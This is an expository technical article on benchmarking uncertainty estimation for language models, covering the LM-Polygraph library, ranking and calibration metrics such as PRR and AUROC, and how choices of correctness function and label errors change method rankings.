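According to LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.estimator*, a new uncertainty method needs a list of the quantities it uses, the level at which it works (whole output, claim or token), a unique name, and a function that returns the scores. Higher scores have to mean more uncertainty. The name should include any settings that affect the scores, so that variants don't get mixed up in the results.

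Suppose a researcher wants to score each answer by its least probable token. The method would take the log-probabilities of the main answer's tokens, negate them, and return the largest value for each question. In the earlier example of a fifty-token sentence with an uncertain year, the year has a probability of 0.1, so the score is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. A sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, so this method, unlike perplexity, would rank the sentence with the year as more uncertain. Adding the method takes a few lines of code and no extra generation, and the runner can compare it with all the existing methods on the same answers.

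A method that needs a new computation, such as comparing samples with a different similarity model, takes more work because the researcher has to write a calculator for it and register it with the library. The calculator can use the results of other calculators, but the runner stops with an error if two calculators depend on each other's output.

LM-Polygraph's quality metrics are separate modules, so users can test the same uncertainty scores against several definitions of a good answer. The metrics include word-overlap measures such as ROUGE and BLEU, and others that use trained models. AlignScore and COMET, two of the model-based metrics, are central to the later benchmark. AlignScore rates how well one text supports another, and COMET rates translations.

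### The 2023 demonstration

The November 2023 paper *LM-Polygraph* presented the library and a chat website where users could pick a language model and an uncertainty method and see a confidence score with each reply. The site offered open models with up to 13 billion parameters, and people with an access key could also use ChatGPT or GPT-4 with black-box methods.

The paper's benchmark was much smaller than the later one. It tested most of the library's 19 methods on two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna v1.5 and LLaMA-2. It used two datasets for each of three tasks: translation (WMT-14 from German and from French), summarization (XSum for news and AESLC for email subject lines), and question answering (CoQA and bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories). The quality metrics were ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and BERTScore, which compares words by their representations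 in a smaller language model. Simple white-box scores usually did best. But the benchmark had no multiple-choice questions or mathematics, and half of its quality results relied on word overlap, so this result was weak evidence about question answering in general.

### The published test design

The larger benchmark, which Vashurin and colleagues published in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2025, uses seven datasets to test scores for whole outputs:

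| Dataset | Task | Examples in the prompt | Average reference length (tokens) | Quality metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation about a text | Earlier questions from the conversation | 4 | AlignScore |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 5 | 4.3 | AlignScore |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 5 | 3 | Accuracy |
| GSM8k | School mathematics problems | 5 | 128.6 | Accuracy |
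| XSum | News summaries | None | 30.4 | ROUGE-L and AlignScore |
| WMT-14 | French to English | None | 32.9 | COMET and AlignScore |
| WMT-19 | German to English | None | 33.5 | COMET and AlignScore |

Most of the prompts follow the format of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, which makes it easier to compare the models' accuracy with published results. The white-box tests use base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompts are texts for the model to continue. For each dataset, the maximum output length is the 99th percentile of the reference output lengths in the training set. This limit suits models that answer in the style of the dataset, but it would cut off a chat model that starts with an explanation. The formatted datasets are available from LM-Polygraph's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

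Each dataset contributes at most 2,000 test items, except MMLU, which contributes up to 100 questions per subject. Its total can reach 5,700, nearly three times the limit for any other dataset. This gives MMLU extra weight in analyses that pool all outputs, but not in averages over datasets. In pooled analyses, the shortest outputs are likely to be mostly MMLU answers, because these are often a single letter.

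The benchmark sets aside 1,000 training items per dataset for density methods and also uses them to convert raw scores into readable confidence scores. Density methods therefore learn from examples of the same task they are tested on. A developer whose users ask all kinds of questions would rarely have such well-matched data, so these tests, if anything, overstate how well density methods would work for that developer.

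### From preprint to journal

The June 2024 preprint of Vashurin and colleagues already used the same seven datasets, but the authors changed much else before publication:

| | June 2024 preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Listed methods | 26 | 29 |
| Models for whole outputs | Mistral 7B v0.2, Stable LM 2 12B | The same two, their instruction-tuned versions and GPT-4o-mini |
| Claim-level tests | English; two models | English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese; four models |
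| Quality on CoQA and TriviaQA | Accuracy and AlignScore | AlignScore |
| Overall comparison | Average rank | Average PRR |

The published list drops two groups of ensemble methods, which the preprint listed but left out of its main comparisons. It adds five black-box methods: two kinds of verbalized confidence, LabelProb, and black-box versions of semantic entropy and P(True). The preprint doesn't mention the exception for MMLU, but it reports results on 33,000 outputs from two models. With 2,000 items from each of seven datasets, two models would produce only 28,000 outputs, so the exception probably applied from the start.

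The preprint and the published version give the same main advice. Both favour token-probability methods for very short outputs and sample-diversity methods for long ones, and both treat MSP as a strong baseline. However, the leading group for question answering changed. In the preprint, it was MSP, SAR, lexical similarity and SentenceSAR, a version of SAR without the token weights. In the published version, CCP and HUQ-MD joined the group and SentenceSAR dropped out. On CoQA with Mistral, MSP narrowly led in the preprint but came second to Deg in the published version.

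The switch from ranks to PRR could explain part of this. If three methods have PRRs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.30, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, which treats the gaps of 0.01 and 0.40 as equal. Averaging PRR instead keeps the size of each gap, so large wins and losses affect a method's average more than small ones.

The scores also changed, mainly for short outputs. Both versions report PRR by output length, and for outputs of 25 characters or more, no method they share differs by more than 0.02. CCP's PRR fell from 0.69 to 0.59 on outputs of one or two characters and rose from 0.53 to 0.62 on outputs of 7 to 24 characters. The published version seems to keep the earlier results for long outputs and recalculate those for short ones. It uses AlignScore to measure whether the model's answer supports the reference, so a correct answer with an added explanation still scores high. The preprint doesn't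 describe this step. If the step was new, it could account for some of the changes, but neither version gives a reason for them.

The published charts are still captioned "the lower the better", a leftover from the preprint that was correct for average ranks but is wrong for PRR.

The broader range of models and methods also made it possible to show, as the preprint could not, that among the black-box methods, verbalized confidence did best on MMLU but worse than sample-diversity methods on CoQA and TriviaQA.

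### Releases and recent additions

Much of the new material in the published benchmark first appeared in releases of the *LM-Polygraph* software. According to the release notes, version 0.3.0 added claim-level scoring and a way to calibrate scores without changing their order. Version 0.4.0 added instruction-tuned models, more methods based on the model's own verdict, access to models through OpenAI's API, and claim-level tests in Chinese and Arabic.

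Some changes affect existing results. Version 0.3.0 corrected the calculation of entropy, and version 0.4.0 introduced a limit on the share of outputs rejected when computing PRR. Two papers that report "PRR from LM-Polygraph" may therefore have calculated it differently, and readers need the version number and settings to find out.

For version 0.5.0, LM-Polygraph's *Uncertainty Estimation Toolkit for Transformer Language Models* lists 37 methods and includes examples for vLLM, models that take images, and any service compatible with OpenAI's interface. The 2023 chat website is now marked as obsolete and unsupported. By January 2026, the repository listed a 38th method, BoostedProb, but version 0.5.0 was still the recommended tagged release. A code tracker's entry for the paper by Vashurin and colleagues dates the latest change to 18 May 2026.

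The documentation is sometimes out of date. The first example for version 0.5.0 shows a mean token entropy of −6.50 for a Qwen2.5 model, although entropy cannot be negative. *Basic usage* shows the same number, to the last decimal place, for pointwise mutual information with a BLOOMz model. The developers apparently changed the model and the method in the example but kept the old output.

Ten of the methods listed for version 0.5.0 are missing from the published benchmark. Several of them use attention weights, including Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification (RAUQ), which needs only one generation. EigenScore measures how much the samples differ in the model's internal representations, and CoCoA combines the model's confidence in an answer with the agreement between samples. The software also still includes the ensemble methods that the published list dropped. The published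 ranking includes none of these methods, so a developer who picks one has to look for evidence elsewhere or rerun the benchmark.

Members of the team that maintains the suite developed the CCP, HUQ, RAUQ and CoCoA methods it includes. CCP and HUQ are in the leading group for question answering in the published benchmark. Shared calculators and open code make it hard to favour one's own method within a run. But the team also chose the datasets, models and quality metrics, so results from other groups are especially valuable for these methods.

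## How a suite turns scores into a ranking

A benchmark run gives each output one quality score and an uncertainty score from each method. For each dataset and model, the suite reduces these scores to one number per method, then combines the numbers across datasets and models to rank the methods. Some of the quality scores are wrong, which can change the ranking, but the usual metrics treat them all as correct.

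### Rank correlation, AUROC and precision-recall

The most direct metric is rank correlation, which measures how closely the order by confidence follows the order by quality. LM-Polygraph includes Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Suppose four summaries have quality scores of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.10. If a method swaps the best two, five of the six pairs are right and tau is 0.67. Swapping the last two gives the same tau, even though it ranks a useless summary above a good one. Vashurin and colleagues consider rank correlation uninformative because it doesn't show how much quality a system gains by using the method.

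AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong output in which a method gives the wrong output higher uncertainty, with ties counting as half. A random method scores 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, which makes AUROC easy to interpret across datasets. But it needs every output to be either right or wrong, and summaries and translations have graded quality, so they need a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a translation that scores 0.51 counts as right, the same as one that scores 0.99, while one that scores 0.49 counts as wrong.

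The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) measures how well a method finds wrong outputs. The system flags outputs one by one, starting with the most uncertain. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong outputs flagged so far. The common version, average precision, is the mean of the precision values recorded each time the system flags a wrong output.

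A random method's PR-AUC is roughly the error rate, so values from datasets with different error rates are hard to compare. In claim-level tests by Vashurin and colleagues, the sequence-probability method had an AUROC of 0.65 and a PR-AUC of 0.33 on English biographies by Mistral 7B, where 20.5% of claims were unsupported. On Russian biographies by another model, where 58.6% were unsupported, the method was worse at ordering claims, with an AUROC of 0.59, but its PR-AUC was higher, at 0.74.

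### PRR on five answers

A rejection curve shows how the average quality of the remaining outputs changes as a system rejects more and more of the uncertain ones. PRR compares the area under this curve with the areas for a random order and for the best possible order:

PRR = (A_method − A_random) / (A_best − A_random)

If five answers, three of them right, are ordered from most to least certain, the area is the mean of five averages: the quality of the top answer alone, of the top two, and so on up to all five.

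| Order, most certain first | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | All 5 | Mean | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.870 | 1.00 |
| Right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.803 | 0.75 |
| Right, right, wrong, wrong, right | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.753 | 0.57 |
| Right, wrong, right, right, wrong | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.703 | 0.38 |

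In a random order, each position has a 60% chance of holding a right answer, so the expected value of every average is 0.60. The second row's PRR is therefore (0.803 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60) = 0.75. The worst order, with both wrong answers first, has a PRR of −1.16, so PRR can fall below −1, although it can never exceed 1.

The last two rows both have an AUROC of 0.67, because each order puts the right answer first in four of the six right–wrong pairs. Their PRRs differ because more confident errors lower PRR more. Each order can be made from the second row by swapping one right answer with the wrong answer right after it. A swap at positions k and k + 1 lowers only the top-k average, by 1/k. Swapping positions 2 and 3 therefore lowers one average by 0.50, while swapping positions 4 and 5 lowers one by 0.25. Either swap lowers AUROC by the same amount, 1/6, because it reverses one of the six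 pairs.

The same happens on a larger scale in a real dataset. With 2,000 outputs, the most certain output has about eight times the average weight in the area, and the middle-ranked output has about 0.7 times the average. This weighting suits a system that will accept only its most certain answers, but a few outputs at the top can move the score noticeably.

The extra weight on confident errors comes from dividing by the number of accepted outputs. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tests whether reasoning makes image-reading models overconfident, also describes a generalized risk, the probability that an output is both accepted and wrong. Generalized risk divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all outputs. Every swap of neighbours then changes the score by the same amount, and the last two orders in the table tie again.

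### Why LM-Polygraph uses PRR

Vashurin and colleagues chose PRR mainly because it averages the outputs' quality scores directly and so needs no threshold on quality. In the example with four summaries, swapping the best two lowers PRR from 1 to 0.98, while swapping the last two lowers it to 0.57. Kendall's tau gave both mistakes the same score. PRR assumes that equal steps in quality are equally valuable, so raising a translation from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as much as raising one from 0.8 to 1.0. For MMLU and GSM8k, where answers are either right or wrong, AUROC would not need a threshold either.

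PRR also depends much less on the model's accuracy than the raw area does. *The Cost of Reasoning* uses PRR because a change in accuracy could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the uncertainty scores. Ou and colleagues report the raw area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The curve plots the error rate among accepted answers, so a lower area is better. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, P(True) had an AUROC of 37.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, clearly worse than chance. But its AURC was 87.3, about ten points better than that of sequence probability, which had an AUROC of 47.3. This is probably because more of the answers that P(True) scored were correct, which improves the raw area.

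The drawback of correcting for accuracy is that PRR doesn't show how much a system can gain. On a large dataset, the best order raises average accuracy over the curve by about 31 percentage points when 60% of answers are right, but only by about 5 when 95% are right. A PRR of 0.5 therefore means a gain of about 15 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area* computes the area as in the five-answer example. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.ue_metric* rescales quality to run from 0 to 1, which does not change PRR, and estimates the random baseline by shuffling the outputs 1,000 times.

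Three details of this code can mislead a reader of the results:

- The runner saves both the raw area and the normalised value. In the second row of the table, these are 0.803 and 0.75, and only the second is what papers call PRR.
- The code doesn't average over ties. If a method gives all five answers the same score, its PRR should be 0. But if the answers happen to be stored in the order right, right, wrong, right, wrong, the code can return 0.75. The effect shrinks in a large, well-shuffled dataset, but methods that count meanings among five samples produce a great many ties.
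- If all outputs have the same quality, for example because the model got every question right, there is nothing to rank. The code returns 0.5 for every method in this case, which looks like a respectable result.

### Where the rejection curve stops

By default, LM-Polygraph computes PRR over the whole rejection curve. Users can limit it to the first part of the curve, and with a limit of 0.5 the result is named `prr_0.5`. The main text of Vashurin and colleagues' paper defines PRR without a limit, but *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) counts only the first half of the curve, citing 2025 work by Vashurin and colleagues. Anyone reproducing a published PRR should check the limit in the configuration file.

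Other papers stop at different points. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) stops at 50%, as does *ReDAct* (2026), which passes an agent's uncertain decisions to another model. *Why Don't You Know?* stops at 75%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports PRR at both 30% and 50%. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, to match the share of hallucinations in each.

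The usual reason for a limit is that nobody would run a system that rejects most of its outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* adds that heavy rejection inflates the quality scores artificially. Both points are reasonable, but the limit changes what PRR rewards. With five answers and a limit of 50%, LM-Polygraph's code uses only the top-4 and all-5 averages:

| Order, most certain first | AUROC | PR-AUC | PRR, whole curve | PRR, 50% limit |
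|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Right, wrong, right, right, wrong | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Right, right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.67 |

The limit makes the last two orders swap places, because the score here then depends only on whether the single most uncertain answer is wrong. The second order scores perfectly despite an error in second place, and the third scores worse than random. PR-AUC ranks these two orders the same way as the limited PRR because it also gives more weight to the most uncertain answers.

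The example with five answers exaggerates the effect, but it also occurs in large datasets. With 2,000 outputs and a limit of 50%, the order of the most certain thousand has no influence on PRR, so a confident error has the same effect in first place as in 900th. The limited version is the better guide for a system that sends its least certain tenth or quarter of outputs to a person. For a system that acts only on its most certain answers, I would trust the whole curve more. PRR values with different limits are different metrics, and papers should not put them in the same column.

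### Calibration metrics

Calibration metrics, unlike the ranking metrics, depend on the scale of the scores. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size, while the maximum calibration error (MCE) takes only the largest gap. Both errors are low when average confidence is close to accuracy within each group.

The Brier score instead measures the error on each answer separately. It is the mean of (confidence − correctness)², where correctness is 1 or 0, and lower is better. The score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but poor calibration can outweigh a perfect ranking. In the earlier example of ten answers, the perfect ranking (0.95 for right answers, 0.85 for wrong ones) has a Brier score of 0.36, while a confidence of 0.5 for every answer gives a better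 score of 0.25.

Both metrics need a confidence between 0 and 1, which many uncertainty methods don't produce. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.ece* turns uncertainty into confidence by reversing the sign, then sorts the results into 20 groups between 0 and 1. By default it doesn't rescale them, so an uncertainty score of 0.375 becomes a confidence of −0.375, which belongs to no group and adds no error. A method with only positive uncertainty scores therefore gets an ECE of 0, the same as a perfectly calibrated method.

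Vashurin and colleagues avoid this problem in the published benchmark by converting raw scores into confidence scores before measuring the mean squared error between confidence and quality. This error equals the Brier score when quality is either 0 or 1, and they report it separately from PRR. Their better conversions use held-out examples to estimate the expected quality at each uncertainty score, so a method doesn't lose points merely for using a different scale.

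### Averaging ranking and calibration together

Ou and colleagues rank 16 methods by their average performance over seven metrics: AUROC, PR-AUC, ECE, MCE, the Brier score, AURC, and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). Deg and EigV come first and sequence probability second. This average is problematic because ECE, MCE, and the Brier score depend on the scale of the scores.

For the earlier samples Paris, Paris, Paris and Lyon, Deg is 0.375 and EigV is 2. If confidence is one minus uncertainty, Deg gives 0.625 and EigV gives −1, so the squared errors for a right answer are 0.14 and 4. Deg and EigV could therefore rank all the questions in a dataset identically and still get very different Brier scores, because Deg lies between 0 and 1 while EigV can exceed 1. A suite can rescale EigV first, but then the result depends on the rescaling rule. Ou and colleagues presumably did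 rescale, since Deg and EigV have the same ECE on TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B (50.25 on a scale of 0 to 100).

Rescaling alone doesn't make the combined ranking fair, as other results from the same test show:

| Method | AUROC (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71.0 | 73.9 | 69.4 |
| Deg | 69.9 | 50.3 | 45.3 |
| Sequence probability | 67.6 | 52.4 | 36.9 |
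| Eccentricity | 36.6 | 40.6 | 33.2 |

Eccentricity has the worst AUROC of all 16 methods here, well below chance, but the best ECE and Brier score. The model got most of these questions wrong, so a method could look well calibrated by giving low confidence to everything. This may also explain the gap between perplexity and sequence probability. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each average 0.9 but multiply to 0.59, and the lower number is closer to the accuracy of a model that is usually wrong. For a model that is usually right, multiplying would make calibration worse.

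The average also counts one measurement twice. AUARC averages the accuracy of the accepted answers, and AURC averages their error rate. The two add up to about 100 for every method, so neither adds information to the other, but Ou and colleagues classify one as a ranking metric and the other as a coverage metric. They also plot the ranks for each group of metrics separately, and these plots are better for choosing a method than the combined rank.

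### Averaging over datasets and models

Mean rank ignores the size of each lead, and it also depends on which other methods are in the table. Suppose method A has PRRs of 0.60 and 0.50 on two datasets, and method B has 0.63 and 0.40. Each ranks first once, so both have a mean rank of 1.5. If the table also includes two near-copies of B, one with PRRs of 0.62 and 0.39 and the other with 0.61 and 0.38, A falls to fourth on the first dataset and stays first on the second. Its mean rank becomes 2.5, while B's stays at 1.5, even though their scores haven't changed and A still has the higher mean PRR (0.55 against 0.515).

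Near-copies of the same method are common in these suites. Vashurin and colleagues' table of PRR by output length has 31 rows, and 11 of them are for variants of four methods: EigV, Deg, eccentricity and lexical similarity. In Ou and colleagues' test with Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, Deg and EigV share first place with AUROCs of 69.88 and 69.87. This is close to one result reported twice, and a method that scores just below them loses two places instead of one.

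A very low score on one dataset can drag down a method's mean PRR. A method with PRRs of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.6 has the same mean as one with 0.2 on all three datasets. A developer whose task resembles one of the first two datasets should prefer the first method, so the results for each dataset matter more than either kind of average. The average also depends on which datasets the suite includes.

### How large a lead has to be

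Even on one dataset, a small lead may be due to chance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Ou and colleagues give most AUROCs for Qwen3-1.7B a margin of error of 4 to 5 points. Sequence probability scores 56.1, mean token entropy 55.2 and Deg 54.6, so their order is very weak evidence of which method is better. On TriviaQA, most margins of error are below one point.

Margins on GSM8K are also mostly between 3 and 6 points, although it is a much larger dataset, apparently because the model got only about 2% of the answers right. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its precision depends mainly on whichever kind is rarer. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.011 with 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, but 0.045 with 1,960 right and 40 wrong. Old datasets therefore become less useful for comparing uncertainty methods as models improve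 and wrong answers become rarer.

Vashurin and colleagues report error margins for their claim-level scores, but not in their table of PRR by output length. Many of the leading methods in that table differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, which is too little to rank them without an error estimate.

When two methods score the same answers, resampling the questions is a better test of the difference between them than comparing their separate margins, because an unusually hard set of questions tends to hurt both methods. The test draws many new samples of questions from the dataset, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between the methods on each sample. If one method leads in nearly all the samples, its lead is probably real for that model and dataset, even if the separate margins overlap. The saved scores from an LM-Polygraph run are enough for this test.

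## How answers are judged correct, and how that changes the ranking

A correctness function assigns each answer a quality score. Changing that function can change which method ranks first, even if the answers and their uncertainty scores stay the same. Resampling the questions does not reveal wrong quality scores, because every new sample uses the same scores.

### From exact match to model judges

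Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference. This works for MMLU, where the answer is a letter, and for the final number in a GSM8k solution. It is too strict for free-form answers, since it marks "It's Paris" wrong when the reference is "Paris".

Word-overlap measures give partial credit. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the answer and the reference, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. Most papers on uncertainty use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. BLEU instead counts runs of up to four words that both texts share.

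Suppose the reference is "The drug is safe for children" and the model answers "The drug is not safe for children". The answer contains all six words of the reference in order and adds one, so its recall is 1, its precision 0.86 and its F1 score 0.92. The answer "Children can take it" is correct, but it shares only one word with the reference and scores 0.20. Several papers use a threshold of 0.5, which would accept the wrong answer and reject the correct one.

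Learned similarity measures, such as COMET and AlignScore, use a trained model to compare the texts. AlignScore's model is fairly small and was trained on tasks including natural language inference, paraphrasing and fact verification. Vashurin and colleagues prefer AlignScore to word overlap because it agrees better with human annotators and can detect a reversal of meaning like the "not" above. They keep ROUGE-L for summaries so that readers can compare the results with earlier work.

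Vashurin and colleagues' results on summarization show how much the ranking can depend on the choice of quality metric. Most methods based on token probabilities did about as badly as random ordering, or worse. A variant of pointwise mutual information did far better than every other method, but only when the summaries were scored with ROUGE-L. Vashurin and colleagues suspect a flaw in ROUGE-L.

The last option is to have a large language model judge the answer, as Wang and Zhang did with GPT-5.1. This needs no threshold, but the labels depend on which model judges and how its prompt is worded.

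### How label errors distort AUROC

All these functions misjudge some answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that how much these mistakes distort the ranking depends on whether they are related to the uncertainty scores.

Let A be a method's true AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a random wrong one. A suite can only compare answers labelled right with answers labelled wrong. Let t be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and s the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Each pair falls into one of four cases. If label errors are unrelated to the scores, the last column gives the chance that the answer labelled right has the lower uncertainty.

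| Labelled right / labelled wrong | Share of pairs | Chance of lower uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Really right / really wrong | ts | A |
| Really right / really right | t(1 − s) | 0.5 |
| Really wrong / really wrong | (1 − t)s | 0.5 |
| Really wrong / really right | (1 − t)(1 − s) | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives a measured AUROC of 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(t + s − 1). If t and s are both 0.9, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 gets a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with 0.70 gets 0.66. Both values move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same as long as t + s is greater than 1.

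This changes if the correctness function tends to accept wrong answers when the method is confident about them. The chances in the last column and the measured AUROC then rise for that method. If the function instead tends to accept wrong answers when the method is unsure about them, its measured AUROC falls. Two equally good methods can therefore get different results, and a worse method can rank above a better one. More data does not help, because a larger dataset has the same bias.

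Santilli and colleagues conclude that label errors in a method's favour push its measured AUROC above the true value. Their derivation doesn't quite establish this, because label errors also pull the measured value towards 0.5. In the example above, a slight bias might raise 0.74 to 0.76, which is still below the true 0.80. But the conclusion that the ranking can change still holds.

The formula also implies that a judge accurate enough for testing uncertainty methods on a weak model may be too inaccurate for a strong one. Suppose a strong model gets 1,900 of 2,000 answers right, and a judge mislabels 5% of the answers at random. The judge marks 95 right answers and 95 wrong ones as wrong, so half of the answers labelled wrong are really right. A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.65. If the model had given equal numbers of right and wrong answers,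 the same judge would have lowered it only to 0.77.

### Response length

Length is the shared bias that Santilli and colleagues study in detail. Sequence probability tends to give longer answers higher uncertainty, and ROUGE-L's F1 score also penalises long answers, as these replies to a question with the reference "Paris" show:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 |
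| The capital of France is Paris | 0.17 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Paris or Lyon or Marseille | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Lyon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions with a single word each and another 100 with six-word sentences, and half of each group is right. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC as an uncertainty score is 0.5. But an F1 threshold of 0.5 marks all 50 right sentences as wrong. All 50 answers labelled right are now short and 100 of the 150 labelled wrong are long, so the AUROC of length rises to 0.83. For a method that does not depend on length, a true AUROC of 0.70 falls to 0.63.

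PRR needs no threshold, but it has the same problem. Correct sentences still get a quality score of 0.29 when they should get 1, so ranking answers by length would give a PRR of about 0.36 instead of 0.

To see how often this happens, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with four models of about 7 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence. The methods included sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy, semantic entropy and probes, small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal representations whether an answer is right.

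They then changed only the correctness function. The seven functions were ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 (which counts single words), SQuAD's own word-overlap score, BERTScore, a comparison of whole-sentence representations, AlignScore, and the model Qwen2.5-72B as judge.

Both the AUROCs and the order of the methods changed. Sequence probability, perplexity and the probes moved the most relative to each other. Santilli and colleagues also tested answer length as if it were an uncertainty method. It was competitive with the real methods when answers were judged by word overlap or similarity of representations, but came last when they were judged by AlignScore or the model judge. The probes may have had a further advantage, because one was trained on ROUGE-L labels and another on the judge's labels, and a probe can learn the mistakes of the function that labelled its training data.

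To find out which labels to trust, four people compared each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B with its reference. The model judge and AlignScore agreed best with their judgments, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. The ranking of the uncertainty methods was also more stable across these three functions. ROUGE-L recall ignores the length of the answer, but it gives full marks to a list of guesses that includes the right one (see the third row of the table).

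The other functions agreed poorly with people, and some did not agree at all because of a badly chosen threshold. The best threshold varied with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were, so no single threshold works for a whole suite. When Santilli and colleagues plotted scores against length, the F1 scores favoured short answers, while AlignScore and the judge separated correct answers from incorrect ones at all lengths. These plots include only answers on which all four annotators agreed, so they show less about borderline cases. The judge is from the same family as the model that wrote the 450 answers, and the study doesn't test whether this made it more lenient.

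Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may explain why sequence probability ranked so high in the 2023 LM-Polygraph paper, which relied partly on ROUGE-L. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because sequence probability is still among the leading methods for question answering in the later benchmark, which uses AlignScore to rate answers to CoQA and TriviaQA.

### Choosing the function that favours a method

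If the ranking depends on the correctness function, a researcher can pick the one that makes a new method look good. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, measured how much a method can gain from this choice. They first compared the functions on the question-answering datasets CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD, and found that ROUGE and BLEU often disagreed with each other and with model judges about which answers were right.

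They then ranked the methods with each function and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some versions of ROUGE correlated perfectly, because most references have only one or two words, which leaves little room for the versions to differ. On CoQA and SQuAD, the main divide was between the judges and the word-overlap functions.

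BLEU and ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, were partial exceptions. Their rankings of the methods were closer to the judges' rankings than those from other versions of ROUGE. But a function can apparently rank methods much as the judges do without being a good correctness function. The standard code for BLEU returns zero if either text has fewer than four words, and the code for ROUGE-2 does so below two words, so even a perfect one-word answer gets no credit.

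Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 methods finished in the top three. They used the average over several judges as the standard, and then chose the most favourable correctness function and settings for each method. A method would finish in the top three about 21% of the time by chance.

| Method | Top three with averaged judges | Top three with the most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
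| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Sequence probability | 38% | 69% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Least probable token | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| TokenSAR | 6% | 6% |

Scoring an answer by its least probable token went from performing below chance to ranking in the top three in half of the tests. Of the 14 methods, only TokenSAR gained nothing. The favourable results for perplexity and semantic entropy are multiples of one ninth, while the others in the table are multiples of one sixteenth, so the two groups apparently cover different numbers of tests and are less comparable.

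Answer length did better here than in the study by Santilli and colleagues. Even when the judges' verdicts were averaged, it ranked in the top three 31% of the time, so long answers were probably wrong more often in some of these tests. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, so length could vary less. A method that is sensitive to length may therefore be detecting real errors, and a suite shouldn't correct for length before checking whether the link between length and error comes from the labels or the answers.

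### Where model judges fail

Both groups recommend model judges over word overlap, but judges can also fail, for example by applying the wrong standard. In COLLIE, a dataset of writing tasks with strict constraints, many different texts can satisfy the same constraints. If the prompt asks whether the answer means the same as the reference, a judge may reject a valid text because it is about something else. Ielanskyi and colleagues reworded the prompt to present the reference as an example. Even then, only the largest judges produced rankings of the uncertainty methods that correlated with those from exact checks. The judge's sampling temperature made little difference.

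A wrong or vague reference also leads to wrong labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues found obvious problems in most of the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most. One question asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and the reference is "(Wild) at", presumably with a missing "c". Another asks who became Canada's prime minister "in November last year", without giving the year. For a question about an actor, the accepted answers include "County of Sutherland". Checking where judges disagree is therefore an easy way to find bad questions, but deleting every disputed question would also remove some that are merely difficult.

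The human labels of Santilli and colleagues don't reveal errors caused by false references, because they told annotators to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. Agreement with these labels shows that a judge compares texts well, but such a judge can still reject a true answer when the reference is false.

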